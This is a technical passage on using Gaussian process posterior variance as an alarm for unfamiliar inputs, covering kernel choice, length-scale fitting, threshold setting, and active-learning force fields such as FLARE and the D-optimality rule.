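D'Angelo and Henning also explain why the RBF variance tends to follow the density of the training inputs. The posterior variance at a new input x∗ can take the form

k(x∗, x∗) − Σᵢ βᵢ(x∗) k(x∗, xᵢ)

where each training input xᵢ has a weight βᵢ that depends on x∗ and on the other training inputs. A kernel density estimate is a standard way to estimate how common inputs like x∗ are. It puts a small bell curve on every training input and adds up their heights at x∗. The sum in the formula has the same form apart from the weights, and the first term is constant for an RBF kernel. The variance is therefore roughly a constant minus the density of the training data.

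This analogy is limited because the weights can be negative, although D'Angelo and Henning take them to be zero or positive. With training points at −1 and 0, a new input at 1, a length scale of 1 and noise variance 0.01, the weight of the point at −1 is −0.35. The GP uses the two training outputs to estimate a slope and extend it, and a density estimate does nothing equivalent. By itself, the point at −1 would reduce the variance at 1 only from 1 to 0.98, but added to the point at 0, it reduces the variance from 0.64 to 0.55.

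### Low variance far from dense data

The RBF kernel can carry such extrapolation much too far. Karvonen and Oates (2026), in *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel*, which is another name for the RBF kernel, prove a striking result for noise-free data with one feature. If n training points lie anywhere in an interval of length L, the posterior variance throughout the interval is at most

2 (2L²/ℓ²)ⁿ / n!

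For 25 points in an interval two length scales long, this limit is 0.005, even if all 25 points are crowded at one end. The table above uses a single training point, so it makes the RBF kernel look better than it is. In an example with two features, Karvonen and Oates placed the data in a corner covering a sixteenth of a square, and the variance was close to zero well outside that corner.

With an RBF kernel, the variance can fall even far from the data because the functions the kernel describes are extremely smooth. Knowing such a function exactly in any small region determines it everywhere. Refitting the length scale doesn't help, because a shorter one slows the fall in variance both near the data and far from it. With a Matérn-3/2 kernel, the variance at a nearby input is at least a constant times the cube of its distance from the closest training input, however much data the user collects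 elsewhere.

Karvonen and Oates recommend a Matérn kernel of order 3/2 or 5/2 as a default. The order sets how smooth the functions are. Users mostly have to choose it by judgment because it is notoriously difficult to estimate from data (Karvonen and Bachoc, 2021, *Scale estimation and rate-unbiasedness for Gaussian processes under smoothness misspecification*).

How much this matters for a fixed-feature predictor depends on the noise and the number of features. Karvonen and Oates consider the RBF kernel far less dangerous when the model includes noise. DFT labels have almost no noise, so a user who predicts them may set the noise variance close to zero, where the problem is worst. But Karvonen and Oates's limit for several features requires training points that form a grid, and with 20 features, even two values per feature give more than a million points.

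They also prove that the variance stays above a positive floor in some cases. Suppose the features include a fluorine column that is zero for every training crystal. For a given length scale, the variance at a fluorine compound then never falls to zero, however many fluorine-free crystals the user adds. The danger is probably greatest for predictors with few features and many computed labels.

### Kernels that come from neural networks

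The outputs of a neural network with random weights follow a Gaussian process when its layers become infinitely wide. The kernel depends on the activation function that each unit applies to its input, most commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. D'Angelo and Henning argue that the likeness to a density estimate fails for ReLU kernels because the prior variance isn't constant and the kernel doesn't fall steadily with distance.

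The simplest ReLU kernel has one hidden layer and no constant terms. With suitable scaling, its prior variance is the input's squared distance from the origin. With one training point at (1, 0) and noise variance 0.01, the posterior variance is about 0.01 at that point but only 0.002 at (0, 0.05), which lies in a perpendicular direction from the origin. An input with no data nearby therefore has a lower variance than the training point.

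In one experiment, D'Angelo and Henning placed 50 training inputs on two concentric rings. The RBF kernel gave high uncertainty in the empty center and in the gap between the rings, but ReLU kernels did not. Finite-width networks behaved much like their infinite-width counterparts. Changing the activation function can help. A cosine activation gives a kernel close to the RBF kernel, with similar variance.

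The advantage of the RBF kernel largely disappeared on images. D'Angelo and Henning fitted GPs to 1,000 images of two handwritten digits, each with 784 pixel values, to tell the two digits apart. They then measured how well the GP's standard deviation separated new images of these digits from images of the other eight digits and from pictures of clothing. The table gives the average AUROC over five pairs of digits:

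| Kernel | Other digits | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| RBF, length scale 1 | 0.849 | 0.893 |
| RBF, length scale 5 | 0.892 | 0.979 |
| RBF, length scale 10 | 0.884 | 0.990 |
| ReLU, one hidden layer | 0.884 | 0.995 |

D'Angelo and Henning attribute the RBF kernel's mediocre results to how it measures distance. Compared pixel by pixel, some unfamiliar images were closer to the training images than some new images of the familiar digits were. No length scale can then give the unfamiliar images a high variance and the familiar ones a low variance.

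The ReLU kernel may succeed on clothing because pictures of clothing usually have more bright pixels than pictures of digits, so they lie farther from the origin and have a higher prior variance. If so, the same kernel would miss unfamiliar images that are mostly dark. The results therefore don't make ReLU kernels a safe choice, but they show that a kernel's behavior in two dimensions doesn't reliably predict its behavior in hundreds.

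### When an assumption deserves its confidence

Accurate predictions and high variance far from the data can also require different kernels. D'Angelo and Henning fitted GPs to 35 noisy measurements spread over two periods of a sine wave. The mean squared error on held-out data was 0.029 with an RBF kernel and 0.014 with a periodic kernel, although both figures varied a lot between repetitions. Outside the range of the data, the RBF kernel's variance rose, but the periodic kernel's stayed low. Choosing the kernel by test error would therefore give a variance that couldn't be used to flag inputs outside that range.

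D'Angelo and Henning support this with a theoretical upper bound on a predictor's error on new data from the training distribution. The bound is low if the predictor fits the data well and the posterior is close to the prior. A narrow prior that contains the right function meets both conditions. But high uncertainty far from the data requires a wide prior, with many functions that agree on the data and differ elsewhere.

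The periodic kernel's low variance is arguably appropriate if the function really is periodic, because an input can be new without its prediction being uncertain. For instance, a molecule's energy depends on how far its parts are rotated around their bonds. Rotating a part by 360 degrees gives the same molecule back, so geometry justifies a periodic kernel for that angle. An RBF kernel on the raw angle would needlessly raise the variance at 370 degrees, which is the same position as 10 degrees.

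The reply is much weaker when the structure comes only from a pattern in the data. *Measuring the robustness of Gaussian processes to kernel choice* (Stephenson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) revisited a textbook analysis of carbon dioxide levels at Mauna Loa in Hawaii. The analysis used a kernel that was the sum of four parts, including one for the yearly cycle, and training data that ended in 2003. In 2019 the level passed 415 parts per million for the first time in human history. The GP's predictions for every month of that year were more than three standard deviations away from 415. The seasonal pattern had continued, but the long-term rise was faster than the model allowed for.

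Stephenson and colleagues then slightly stretched and compressed the time axis for the nonseasonal parts of the kernel. They found a version that did reach 415 in 2019, although random functions drawn from its prior looked almost the same as those drawn from the original. The old data gave no good reason to prefer the original kernel, whose error bars excluded what happened.

A user can keep a structural assumption and still allow for some doubt by adding kernels. If the periodic kernel in the first table supplies 90% of the prior variance and a Matérn kernel the other 10%, the variance at a distance of 30 is 0.20, compared with 0.01 for the periodic kernel alone. The size of the Matérn part reflects how far the user thinks the function may depart from strict repetition. Adding kernels is no guarantee, since the Mauna Loa kernel was also a sum of several parts.

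### Fitting the length scale

Users usually choose the length scale that makes the training answers most probable under the prior. The quantity they maximize is the marginal likelihood, and its logarithm is

−½ yᵀ[K + s²I]⁻¹y − ½ log |K + s²I| − (n/2) log 2π

where n is the number of training points and |K + s²I| is a determinant. Cai (2026), in *Sparsity by Default*, describes the first term as a measure of fit and the second as a penalty for complexity. A short length scale allows very wiggly functions and could explain almost any answers, so it gives only a low probability to each possible set. A long length scale gives a high probability to smooth sets of answers and a tiny one to the rest. The best score usually lies in between, at a length scale that is just short enough to explain the data.

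Two training points are enough to show how this can mislead. Put them at 0 and 1, with noise variance 0.01 and an RBF kernel. The table gives the logarithm of the marginal likelihood for two possible pairs of answers, and the posterior variance at 6, which is five units beyond the nearer point:

| Length scale | Score if the answers are 1 and 1 | Score if the answers are 1 and −1 | Variance at 6 |
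|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −2.83 | −2.84 | 1.00 |
| 1 | −2.24 | −4.10 | 1.00 |
| 3 | −1.31 | −16.4 | 0.86 |
| 10 | −0.58 | −66.8 | 0.19 |

If the two answers differ, the method picks a short length scale and the variance at 6 stays high. If they are equal, the score keeps rising as the length scale grows, and in the limit the variance falls to 0.005 everywhere because the method treats the function as constant. Two equal answers are very weak evidence for a constant function. They are only about twice as probable with a length scale of 10 as with a length scale of 3, yet the longer length scale reduces the variance at 6 by more than three quarters.

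In this example, more data would correct the fit if the function varies between the training points, but would help less if the function is smooth where the data lie and rough elsewhere. Coker and Doshi-Velez (2023), in *Implications of Gaussian Process Kernel Mismatch for Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that fitted kernel parameters typically give the best predictions on in-distribution data but can do poorly on out-of-distribution data when the kernel matches the function poorly. They found some evidence for two of the three remedies they tried: learning the kernel's smoothness from the data, and replacing the Gaussian process with a Student-t process, which gives more probability to extreme functions. They found no such evidence for the third, deep kernel learning, in which a neural network transforms the inputs before they enter the kernel.

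When training examples are scarce, a very high marginal likelihood can be a sign of overfitting. *GP-Adapter* (2026), a method for detecting unfamiliar images from a few examples per class, discards every length scale whose marginal likelihood is above a set ceiling and picks the best of the rest. This avoids the most extreme fits, but the user has to choose the ceiling.

### A separate length scale for each feature

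Automatic relevance determination fits one length scale per feature. Cai illustrates it with 120 data points and two features, only the first of which affects the answer. Maximizing the marginal likelihood gave a length scale of about 1.7 for the first feature and about 140 for the second. A new input that differs from the training data by 20 units in the second feature therefore keeps 99% of its kernel value. This is desirable if the second feature never matters, but the fit shows only that it didn't matter across the training data. If it starts to matter elsewhere, the variance will hardly respond.

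In the extreme case where the fluorine column contains only zeros in the training data, its length scale has no effect on the marginal likelihood, so the fitted value depends on the software's starting point or on a prior the user chose. Suppose there is just one training crystal, the noise variance is 0.01, and a new crystal differs from the training crystal only in having a 1 in the fluorine column. The variance at the new crystal is 0.64 if the column's length scale is 1, and 0.01 if it is 100. Whether fluorine compounds trigger the alarm can therefore depend on a software default.

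Tang, Muthyala and Paulson (2026) prove a more general version in *Isotropic Gaussian Processes Improve Vanilla Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions*. For kernels that depend on distance, the length scales affect the marginal likelihood only through the weighted distances between pairs of training inputs. Ten training points form 45 pairs, so with more than 45 features, some changes to the length scales always leave all 45 distances, and therefore the marginal likelihood, unchanged. These changes can still alter the distances to a new input, and therefore the variance there. With a larger training set, this ambiguity is no longer guaranteed, but the data may still constrain some length scales only weakly.

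Their remedy is to use one length scale for all the features. They tested it in Bayesian optimization, which uses a GP's mean and variance to search for the best input. A single length scale often gave better results, even when the functions varied faster along some features than others. Separate length scales worked better when these differences were largest. A user with many features and few labels therefore has good reason to start with a single length scale, after putting the features on comparable scales.

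### Irrelevant features and high dimension

With a single length scale, every feature contributes to the distance, including those that don't affect the answer. A change in an irrelevant feature can therefore raise the variance and cause a false alarm. Many irrelevant features together can also hide a change that matters.

Suppose the features are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The squared distance between two inputs then averages 2p for p features, with a standard deviation of √(8p). If one important feature shifts by five of its standard deviations, the average squared distance between a new input and the training inputs rises by 25. With ten features, that increase is 2.8 standard deviations of the squared distance and is easy to detect. With a thousand features, the average rises from 2,000 to 2,025, an increase of only 0.28 standard deviations.

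No single length scale shared by all features can undo this. With a length scale of 1 and a thousand features, the kernel between two typical inputs is about exp(−1000), so even familiar inputs have a variance close to 1. With a length scale of √1000, the typical kernel value is 0.368 without the shift and 0.363 with it, so the variance hardly changes. Real features are usually correlated, so a thousand of them behave like a smaller number of independent ones, and the effect is milder.

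Irrelevant features can make it much harder for image classifiers to detect unfamiliar images. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) took fixed features from four networks trained on ImageNet. They scored new images by Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from the training data after allowing for the spread and correlation of the features. Keeping only the combinations of features that best separated the familiar images from a particular unfamiliar set raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but choosing them required examples of the unfamiliar images. The best combinations also depended on the shift, and those chosen to detect one unfamiliar set made detection of two others worse.

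### Checking the kernel on held-out groups

The held-out groups that test the features can also test the kernel. The user removes a group, refits the length scales and noise on the remaining data, and computes the variance for the held-out group and a random sample of ordinary held-out inputs. Refitting is essential because a length scale fitted with the group included reflects how the answers vary there. The AUROC measures how well the variance separates the group from the ordinary inputs.

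The errors on the group show whether this separation is useful. Low variance with large errors means the kernel understates the uncertainty, the features omit something relevant, or the relation between inputs and answers has changed. The user can try a Matérn kernel, a shorter length scale or a wider prior before changing the features. High variance with small errors suggests that irrelevant features dominate the distance or that the length scale is too short.

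A useful score for comparing kernels is the negative log predictive density, which Tang and colleagues also used. If the prediction for a point is off by e and its total variance, including noise, is v, the score is

½ log(2πv) + e²/(2v)

A lower score is better. For an error of 2, the score is 8.2 if the variance is 0.25 and 2.1 if it is 4. For an error of 0.2, the scores are 0.3 and 1.6. The score penalizes a large error with a small variance much more than a small error with a large variance. A user comparing kernels this way should use several groups, because different shifts involve different features, and keep one more group for the final test.

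Some checks don't require new labels. D'Angelo and Henning suggest generating low-variance inputs and checking whether they resemble the training data. In materials screening, the user could instead inspect the crystals with the lowest variance in a large unlabeled pool. If any come from an unfamiliar chemical family, either the kernel or the features fail to separate them from the training data.

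The user can also test whether the decision depends on an arbitrary choice of kernel. Stephenson and colleagues search for the smallest change to the kernel that would reverse the decision, then judge whether the changed kernel is as reasonable as the original. They do this by comparing random functions drawn from the two priors. They also refit the original kernel to resampled data many times and check whether the changed kernel differs from the original by more than these refits do.

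They applied this to a GP that predicts a hospital patient's heart rate an hour and a half ahead and raises an alarm if the 95th percentile of the prediction exceeds 130 beats per minute. The original kernel gave no alarm. The kernel describes a mixture of fast and slow variations, and changing the strength of each by at most 24% was enough to set off the alarm. The changed kernel passed both checks, so the data and the user's general beliefs about heart rates didn't settle whether to raise an alarm. For a second patient, whose heart rate was falling at the end of the record, the kernel that reversed the decision failed both checks. This suggests that the decision is robust but doesn't prove it, because the search may have missed a reasonable kernel that would also reverse it.

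## Setting an alarm on the variance

An alarm on the variance sounds when the posterior variance at a new input exceeds a threshold. The variance doesn't depend on the correct output, so the alarm can sound before anyone has seen a wrong prediction. This matters most in atomic simulations, where the predicted forces move the atoms. A bad prediction at one step leads to a more unusual arrangement at the next, so the warning is most useful before the atoms move.

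### Choosing the threshold

One way to choose a threshold is to decide what fraction of familiar inputs may set off a false alarm, such as 5%. The user sets aside some inputs from the original dataset, fits the GP to the rest, and computes the variance at each held-out input. The threshold is the value that only 5% of these variances exceed. The held-out inputs must not duplicate or nearly duplicate training inputs, because the variance there is unusually low. Including them would make the threshold too low, and the alarm would sound too often on ordinary new inputs. Refitting the GP changes the variances, so the user has to recompute the threshold after each refit.

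The number of held-out inputs limits how precisely the user can set the false-alarm rate. For a target of 5%, the true rate has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points with 100 held-out inputs and about half a point with 2,000. A target of 0.1% requires many thousands, because only about one in a thousand familiar inputs should exceed the threshold.

A 5% rate can also be far too high if unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 new inputs are unfamiliar, and the alarm sounds for 80% of those and 5% of the others. Of the 575 alarms, 495 are false. Raising the threshold until only 0.5% of familiar inputs exceed it might reduce the correct alarms from 80 to 60, but it would reduce the false ones to about 50. Whether the higher threshold is better depends on the consequences of false and missed alarms. An extra DFT calculation may take a few minutes of computer time, while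 a missed warning in an aircraft could cause an accident.

The other way is to decide how much uncertainty is acceptable, for example 10 GPa for a bulk modulus. This is closer to what the user cares about, but it works only if the variance is the right size, and it doesn't set the number of false alarms in advance.

### Single inputs and batches

For a single input, the user only has to compare one variance with the threshold and decide whether to trust that prediction. For a batch, the question is whether the new data as a whole differ from the old, and a few alarms are no evidence that they do. With a threshold that 5% of familiar inputs exceed, a batch of 200 familiar inputs should give about 10 alarms. If the inputs are independent, the standard deviation of this number is

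√(200 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 3.1

A batch with 24 alarms is therefore about 4.5 standard deviations above the expected number. The exact chance of at least 24 alarms is about 1 in 14,000. A bell curve would give roughly 1 in 350,000, because it understates the chance of unusually high counts when the expected count is this small.

This result depends heavily on the inputs being independent. If the batch consists of 50 groups of four near-identical inputs, each group sets off either four alarms or none. Then 24 alarms come from only six groups, and the chance of six or more groups setting off alarms is about 1 in 26. Video frames and successive steps of a simulation often form groups like this. An error in the threshold also matters. If the true false-alarm rate is 8% rather than 5%, the expected number of alarms is 16, and 24 is only about two standard deviations above that.

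Counting alarms also discards information. If every score rises by 0.3 standard deviations and the scores follow a bell curve, the share above the threshold rises from 5% to 8.9%. In a batch of 200, this adds about eight alarms, or 2.6 standard deviations. The average score rises by 4.2 of its own standard deviations, so it shows the shift more clearly. But neither measure would reveal one strange crystal among 200, so a user who cares about individual errors needs an alarm on each crystal as well as one on the batch.

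Resampling can replace the formula for the count. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes a monitor called D3M, which puts a Bayesian last layer on a neural network's features to obtain many plausible classifiers. For each batch, D3M computes the largest share of inputs on which any one plausible classifier disagrees with the main prediction. It does the same for many random batches of held-out familiar data to find how large this share normally gets. A user can compare a new batch's average GP variance with the averages of familiar batches in the same way. If new inputs arrive in groups, the familiar batches should also consist of whole groups.

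Repeated checks produce false alarms even when nothing changes. A weekly batch test with a 1% false-alarm rate has a 65% chance of at least one false alarm in two years. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) therefore also considers the mean time to a false alarm, which is the reciprocal of the false-alarm rate, or 100 weeks for the weekly test.

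### FLARE

The fullest test of a variance alarm comes from molecular dynamics, which simulates the movement of atoms in very short steps. At one femtosecond per step, simulating a nanosecond takes a million steps, and each step requires the force on every atom. A GP can predict these forces much faster than DFT can calculate them, but the atoms may move into arrangements unlike any in the GP's training data.

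An earlier method by Li, Kermode and De Vita ran new DFT calculations at fixed intervals, for instance every 30 steps. It couldn't rely on the GP's own uncertainty, which did not correlate with the true error. Vandermause, Torrisi and colleagues (2019), in *On-the-Fly Active Learning of Interpretable Bayesian Force Fields for Atomistic Rare Events*, introduced a method called FLARE that does rely on it. Its fixed features are the distances between atoms in neighboring pairs and triplets, and it compares them with an RBF kernel. A simulation proceeds as follows:

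1. The program runs DFT on the starting structure and fits the GP to the forces on some of the atoms.
2. The GP predicts each component of each force, with an epistemic uncertainty (the square root of the posterior variance).
3. If every uncertainty is below the threshold, the atoms move according to the predicted forces.
4. If any uncertainty is above it, the program runs DFT on the current structure, adds the most uncertain atoms to the training data with their surroundings, and refits the kernel and the noise level.

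The threshold is usually one or two times the fitted noise level. DFT forces have almost no random scatter, so this noise consists mostly of effects the model leaves out, such as the influence of distant atoms. Once the epistemic uncertainty is well below this level, more data would improve the predictions very little.

Vandermause and colleagues first tested whether the uncertainty rises when it should. They fitted a GP to one aluminum structure whose atoms they had displaced at random by up to 5% of the lattice parameter (the edge length of the crystal's repeating cube), then applied it to structures with displacements from 1% to 50%. The average epistemic uncertainty rose with the displacement and passed the noise level of 11.53 meV/Å once the displacements exceeded 5%, where the structures became more distorted than the training structure. The noise level was therefore a sensible threshold.

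Beyond 20% displacement, the uncertainty hardly rose, because it cannot exceed the prior uncertainty. The fit set this limit using a structure with an average force component of 0.50 eV/Å, while the average at 50% displacement was 28.6 eV/Å. The GP therefore badly understated its errors on the most distorted structures. This didn't affect the decision to run DFT, because the uncertainty was already above the threshold. But the user could not have used the uncertainty as an error bar, or to tell a moderately unfamiliar structure from an extreme one.

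The next test was a simulation of 32 aluminum atoms, with the threshold equal to the noise level. The program ran DFT often at first and then rarely, with fewer than 50 calculations in the first 5 picoseconds. Vandermause and colleagues then melted the crystal by suddenly speeding up the atoms. The alarm went off repeatedly right after the melting, although the program had received no information about the temperature change. The whole 10-picosecond run needed fewer than 100 DFT calculations.

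The fitted noise level rose sharply in the liquid, whose forces are larger and harder to model, and the threshold rose with it. This kept the number of DFT calculations down. But if the aluminum froze again, the higher threshold would allow more uncertainty in the solid than before the melting. A user who needs accurate forces in both phases could set a separate limit for each.

Setting the threshold at a higher multiple of the noise level can also delay the alarm. In a simulation of silver iodide with a threshold of twice the noise level, the next DFT calculation came 1.1 picoseconds after a rise in temperature. Vandermause and colleagues think the higher threshold contributed to the delay. The run needed only 39 DFT calculations, and the resulting model still reproduced the sharp increase in the movement of silver ions near 420 kelvin, which suggests that the delay did little damage.

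The number of DFT calculations doesn't show how many were necessary. To find out, the user would have to compare the GP's forces with the DFT forces at each alarm and at a random sample of steps without an alarm.

### FLARE's successors

Vandermause, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Active learning of reactive Bayesian force fields*, changed the alarm in a version called FLARE++. It divides the variance by its largest possible value, which gives a score between 0 and 1 that doesn't depend on the fitted kernel parameters, so the threshold keeps its meaning after a refit. FLARE++ has two thresholds. If an atom's score exceeds the higher one, the program runs DFT, then adds every atom whose score exceeds the lower one to the GP's set of reference environments. *Trustworthy Prediction with Gaussian Process Knowledge Scores* (2025) proposes a related score, which measures how much the training data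 reduce the variance.

One test of FLARE++ simulated hydrogen reacting on a platinum surface. When two hydrogen atoms first formed a molecule, about 0.3 picoseconds into the run, the new bond triggered two DFT calculations. The alarm therefore responded to a rare, physically important event, and not only to artificial distortions. The full 3.7-picosecond run needed 216 DFT calculations, compared with 4 to 24 in each of three simpler simulations of platinum or hydrogen alone. The final model gave an activation energy of 0.25 eV for the reaction, close to the measured 0.23 eV.

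A threshold that works in one setup may not work in another. *Unbiased Atomistic Predictions of Crystal Dislocation Dynamics using Bayesian Force Fields* (2024) sets the threshold for running DFT to 10⁻⁴ on a relative scale and advises users to test such values for themselves.

### The D-optimality rule

Some models predict a structure's energy as a weighted sum of m fixed features. For these linear potentials, Podryabinkin and Shapeev (2016), in *Active Learning of Linearly Parametrized Interatomic Potentials*, proposed an alarm that also needs no labels. In its simplest form, it keeps m training structures and puts their features in the rows of a square matrix A. For a new structure with features b, it computes

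C = bA⁻¹

The predicted energy of the new structure is then the sum of the training energies, each multiplied by its entry in C. The extrapolation grade γ is the largest absolute value among these entries. The rule classifies the prediction as interpolation if γ is at most 1 and as extrapolation if it is larger. For example, with training structures at (1, 0) and (0, 1), the predicted energy of a new structure at (3, 0.5) is 3 times the first energy plus 0.5 times the second, so γ is 3.

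When γ exceeds the threshold, the program runs a quantum calculation on the new structure, which then replaces the training structure with the largest entry. This multiplies the size of A's determinant by γ. The determinant measures the volume that the training structures span in feature space, and D-optimality means making that volume as large as possible.

The grade is closely related to a GP's variance. If the training energies have independent noise of variance s² and the prior on the weights is very wide, the posterior variance of the prediction is s² times the sum of the squared entries of C. It therefore lies between s²γ² and ms²γ². Unlike the variance from an RBF kernel, γ has no upper limit, and doubling all the features of a structure doubles its grade. Repeating training points also leaves the grade unchanged. In the earlier linear-kernel example, a hundred training points at (1,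 0) reduced the variance at (30, 0) to 0.09, but with A made up of (1, 0) and (0, 1), the grade there is 30 however many copies the user collects.

Podryabinkin and Shapeev tested several thresholds in simulations of lithium at 300 kelvin. The force errors are in eV/Å:

| Threshold for γ | Quantum calculations | Typical force error | Largest force error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,712 | 0.015 | 0.13 |
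| 1.1 | 1,958 | 0.016 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 873 | 0.016 | 0.13 |
| 11 | 397 | 0.016 | 0.31 |

Raising the threshold from 1 to 11 cut the number of calculations to about a ninth and hardly changed the typical error, but it more than doubled the largest error. Podryabinkin and Shapeev recommend a value between 2 and 11. They also compared the grade γ with the force error at each step of a simulation. For 95% of the structures, the error was between 0.04γ and 0.22γ, so γ predicted its order of magnitude but not its exact size.

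They then ran lithium at its melting temperature and counted a simulation as failed when two atoms came unphysically close. With a fixed potential, half the simulations failed within about 15 picoseconds. Adding a quantum calculation every 100 steps extended this to 150 picoseconds but required 1,500 extra calculations. With the D-optimality alarm, the simulations ran for a total of half a microsecond without a failure and required only about 50 extra calculations. The comparison somewhat favors the alarm, since Li, Kermode and De Vita had used a shorter interval of 30 steps. But the interval alone probably doesn't explain such large differences in reliability and in the number of extra calculations.

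The alarm is especially useful when the program has to examine a very large number of structures. In *Accelerating crystal structure prediction by machine-learning interatomic potentials with active learning*, Podryabinkin, Tikhonov and colleagues (2019) searched for stable forms of boron, evaluating more than 400 million arrangements with about 5,000 DFT calculations. At the end, they recalculated the most promising structures with DFT rather than relying on the alarm alone.

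### Present practice

Many simulations now start from a large network that has already learned from a broad database, and researchers use an alarm to choose extra structures for further training. Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin (2026), in *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials*, reviewed more than seventy studies and describe four main kinds of score:

- **Bayesian variance**, as in FLARE.
- **The extrapolation grade.** Values above 1 indicate extrapolation, and a value of about 10 or more typically means that the prediction is too unreliable to use even temporarily.
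- **Disagreement in a committee** of typically three to eight separately trained models.
- **Coverage**, which measures how far a structure lies from the training data or whether it fills a gap in them. The features can come from a frozen pretrained network.

No uncertainty score is best in every case. In some tests, committee disagreement correlated weakly and inconsistently with the true error, but in a benchmark of defects in metals, the rank correlation between the two was 0.88 for energies and 0.70 for forces. The review finds that such alarms often reduce the number of quantum calculations by a factor of ten or more compared with simulations that use DFT throughout. Choosing training structures at random is a harder baseline to beat. In at least one case it did better than active selection, which can pick distorted structures that have little to do with the task.

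An alarm also assesses only the structures that a simulation reaches. Chepkasov and colleagues describe simulations of acetylacetone, a molecule in which a proton can jump from one oxygen atom to another. At 350 kelvin, an ordinary simulation produced no jumps in half a nanosecond. When researchers used the model's uncertainty to push the simulation toward unfamiliar structures, there were 90 jumps. If an alarm had stayed silent during the ordinary simulation, that would not have been evidence that the model could handle a jump.

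### A taxiing aircraft and a fluid simulation

Variance alarms have had fewer tests outside atomistic simulation. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2023), in *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, studied a neural network that uses images from an aircraft's wing camera to estimate how far the nose wheel is from the runway's centerline. They fitted a GP to predict the network's error from its internal activations, which they first compressed to fewer dimensions.

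The network learned from simulated images of a clear noon, and the GP learned from 600 images of clear and overcast noons. Asaadi and colleagues then tested the GP on a foggy noon and a clear evening. The distribution of its standard deviations shifted noticeably upward in both. Asaadi and colleagues suggest raising an alarm when the GP's standard deviation is more than two standard deviations above its average for familiar images.

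In one drive on a clear noon, the GP's uncertainty was also above this line for roughly the first 350 images. These warnings were useful even though the GP had learned from that environment, because some of the network's errors there fell outside the GP's two-standard-deviation band. Asaadi and colleagues suspect that the 600 training images covered that part of the environment poorly. The flagged images were consecutive, so the 350 alarms are closer to a single event than to 350 independent ones.

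Ebert, Catalan Aragall and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared a GP with four other methods on a network that replaces part of a fluid simulation. The network learned from the swirling flow behind a cylinder. The test data had three grades of shift: a calmer region of the same flow, a smooth flow between two plates, and random numbers. The table gives the AUROC with which each method separated these from familiar data:

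| Method | Calmer region | Flow between plates | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Ensemble of six networks | 0.952 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.615 | 0.718 | 0.783 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.610 | 0.550 | 0.649 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.485 | 0.004 | 0.683 |

Evidential deep learning trains a network to output its own uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units and measures how much the predictions vary, and the Laplace approximation estimates the uncertainty in some of the network's weights. For the flow between plates, the Laplace approximation gave almost every unfamiliar sample a lower uncertainty than the familiar ones, so an alarm set on high uncertainty would have detected unfamiliar samples less well than random guessing.

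The GP would probably score worse on a shift that nobody had seen in advance, because Ebert and colleagues chose its kernel and length scale partly for how well those settings separated these same unfamiliar datasets from the familiar one. They also used only five simulation runs per dataset, and samples from the same run are likely to resemble each other.

### What the alarm misses

A variance alarm cannot detect a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged. Suppose a mechanic remounts the aircraft's camera half a meter to one side. An image that used to mean the aircraft was on the centerline now means it is half a meter off. The GP's training data includes many such images, so its variance stays low while every estimate is wrong by half a meter.

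The alarm also fails when two different inputs have the same features. Each atom's features in FLARE describe only the neighbors within a cutoff distance, so two atoms with the same neighbors inside the cutoff but different surroundings beyond it get the same prediction and the same variance. FLARE++ may also fail to distinguish inputs whose feature vectors differ only in length, because its kernel compares only the vectors' directions. Asaadi and colleagues warn that very different images may produce similar activations, and that the compression step may discard a feature that matters.

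A GP with a linear kernel can also have low variance in places with no data. Podryabinkin and Shapeev give an example with one coordinate x between −4 and 4, where the true energy is x² + x³exp(−x²/2) and the potential has only the features x² and x³. The D-optimality rule picks training points at −4 and 4, and the fitted potential is almost exactly x². At x = 1.73, it predicts 3.00, but the true energy is 4.16. The extrapolation grade at that point is 0.13, too low to trigger an alarm. A GP with a linear kernel on the same two features and a wide prior would have a variance of about 0.02s² there, far less than at the training points. Both methods assume that some weighted sum of the two features is correct, and two measurements are enough to determine the weights.

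Finally, a model can make errors that more data of the same kind would not remove. An alarm for unfamiliar structures doesn't help when the model can't resolve small differences between familiar ones. In the boron search, the potential's typical error on low-energy structures was 11 meV per atom, while four known structures had energies within 8 meV per atom of each other. The potential found only two of the four and turned the other two into one of those it had found.

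### Harmless novelty

False alarms are common because an input can be unfamiliar without being difficult. Ebert and colleagues' GP gave its highest uncertainty to the smooth flow between plates, higher even than to random numbers. They suggest that the network may handle this simple, steady flow well, and warn that a GP can flag data on which the predictions would have been fine.

The networks in *MOOD* often predicted unfamiliar crystals no worse than familiar ones, so distribution shift does not always reduce accuracy. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review of monitoring methods, states too generally that distribution shifts significantly degrade accuracy.

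An alarm should therefore be scored separately on how well it distinguishes new inputs from old ones and how well it distinguishes large errors from small ones. If the first score is high and the second is close to 0.5, the user should change the features or the kernel. Raising the threshold is a poor remedy then, because it silences useful alarms along with useless ones.

### Checks with labeled samples

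The blind spots are all among the inputs that don't set off the alarm, so the user should label a random sample of those. If 60 such inputs all have acceptable errors, the user can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the inputs without an alarm have unacceptable errors. This check works whether the errors come from a concept shift, a collision of features or a misleading kernel, but it doesn't show which is responsible.

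A more sensitive check is to divide each error by the GP's predicted standard deviation, including noise, and square the result. If the predicted uncertainty is accurate, the sum over 50 independent labels should be about 50, with a standard deviation of 10. *Model-free Anomaly Detection for Dynamical Systems with Gaussian Processes* (2026) applies a test of this kind to whole trajectories, with a threshold that depends on how many false alarms the user will accept. The test needs the observed movements, so it can't warn in advance, but it can detect a change in how the system behaves even when all its states are similar to those in the training data.

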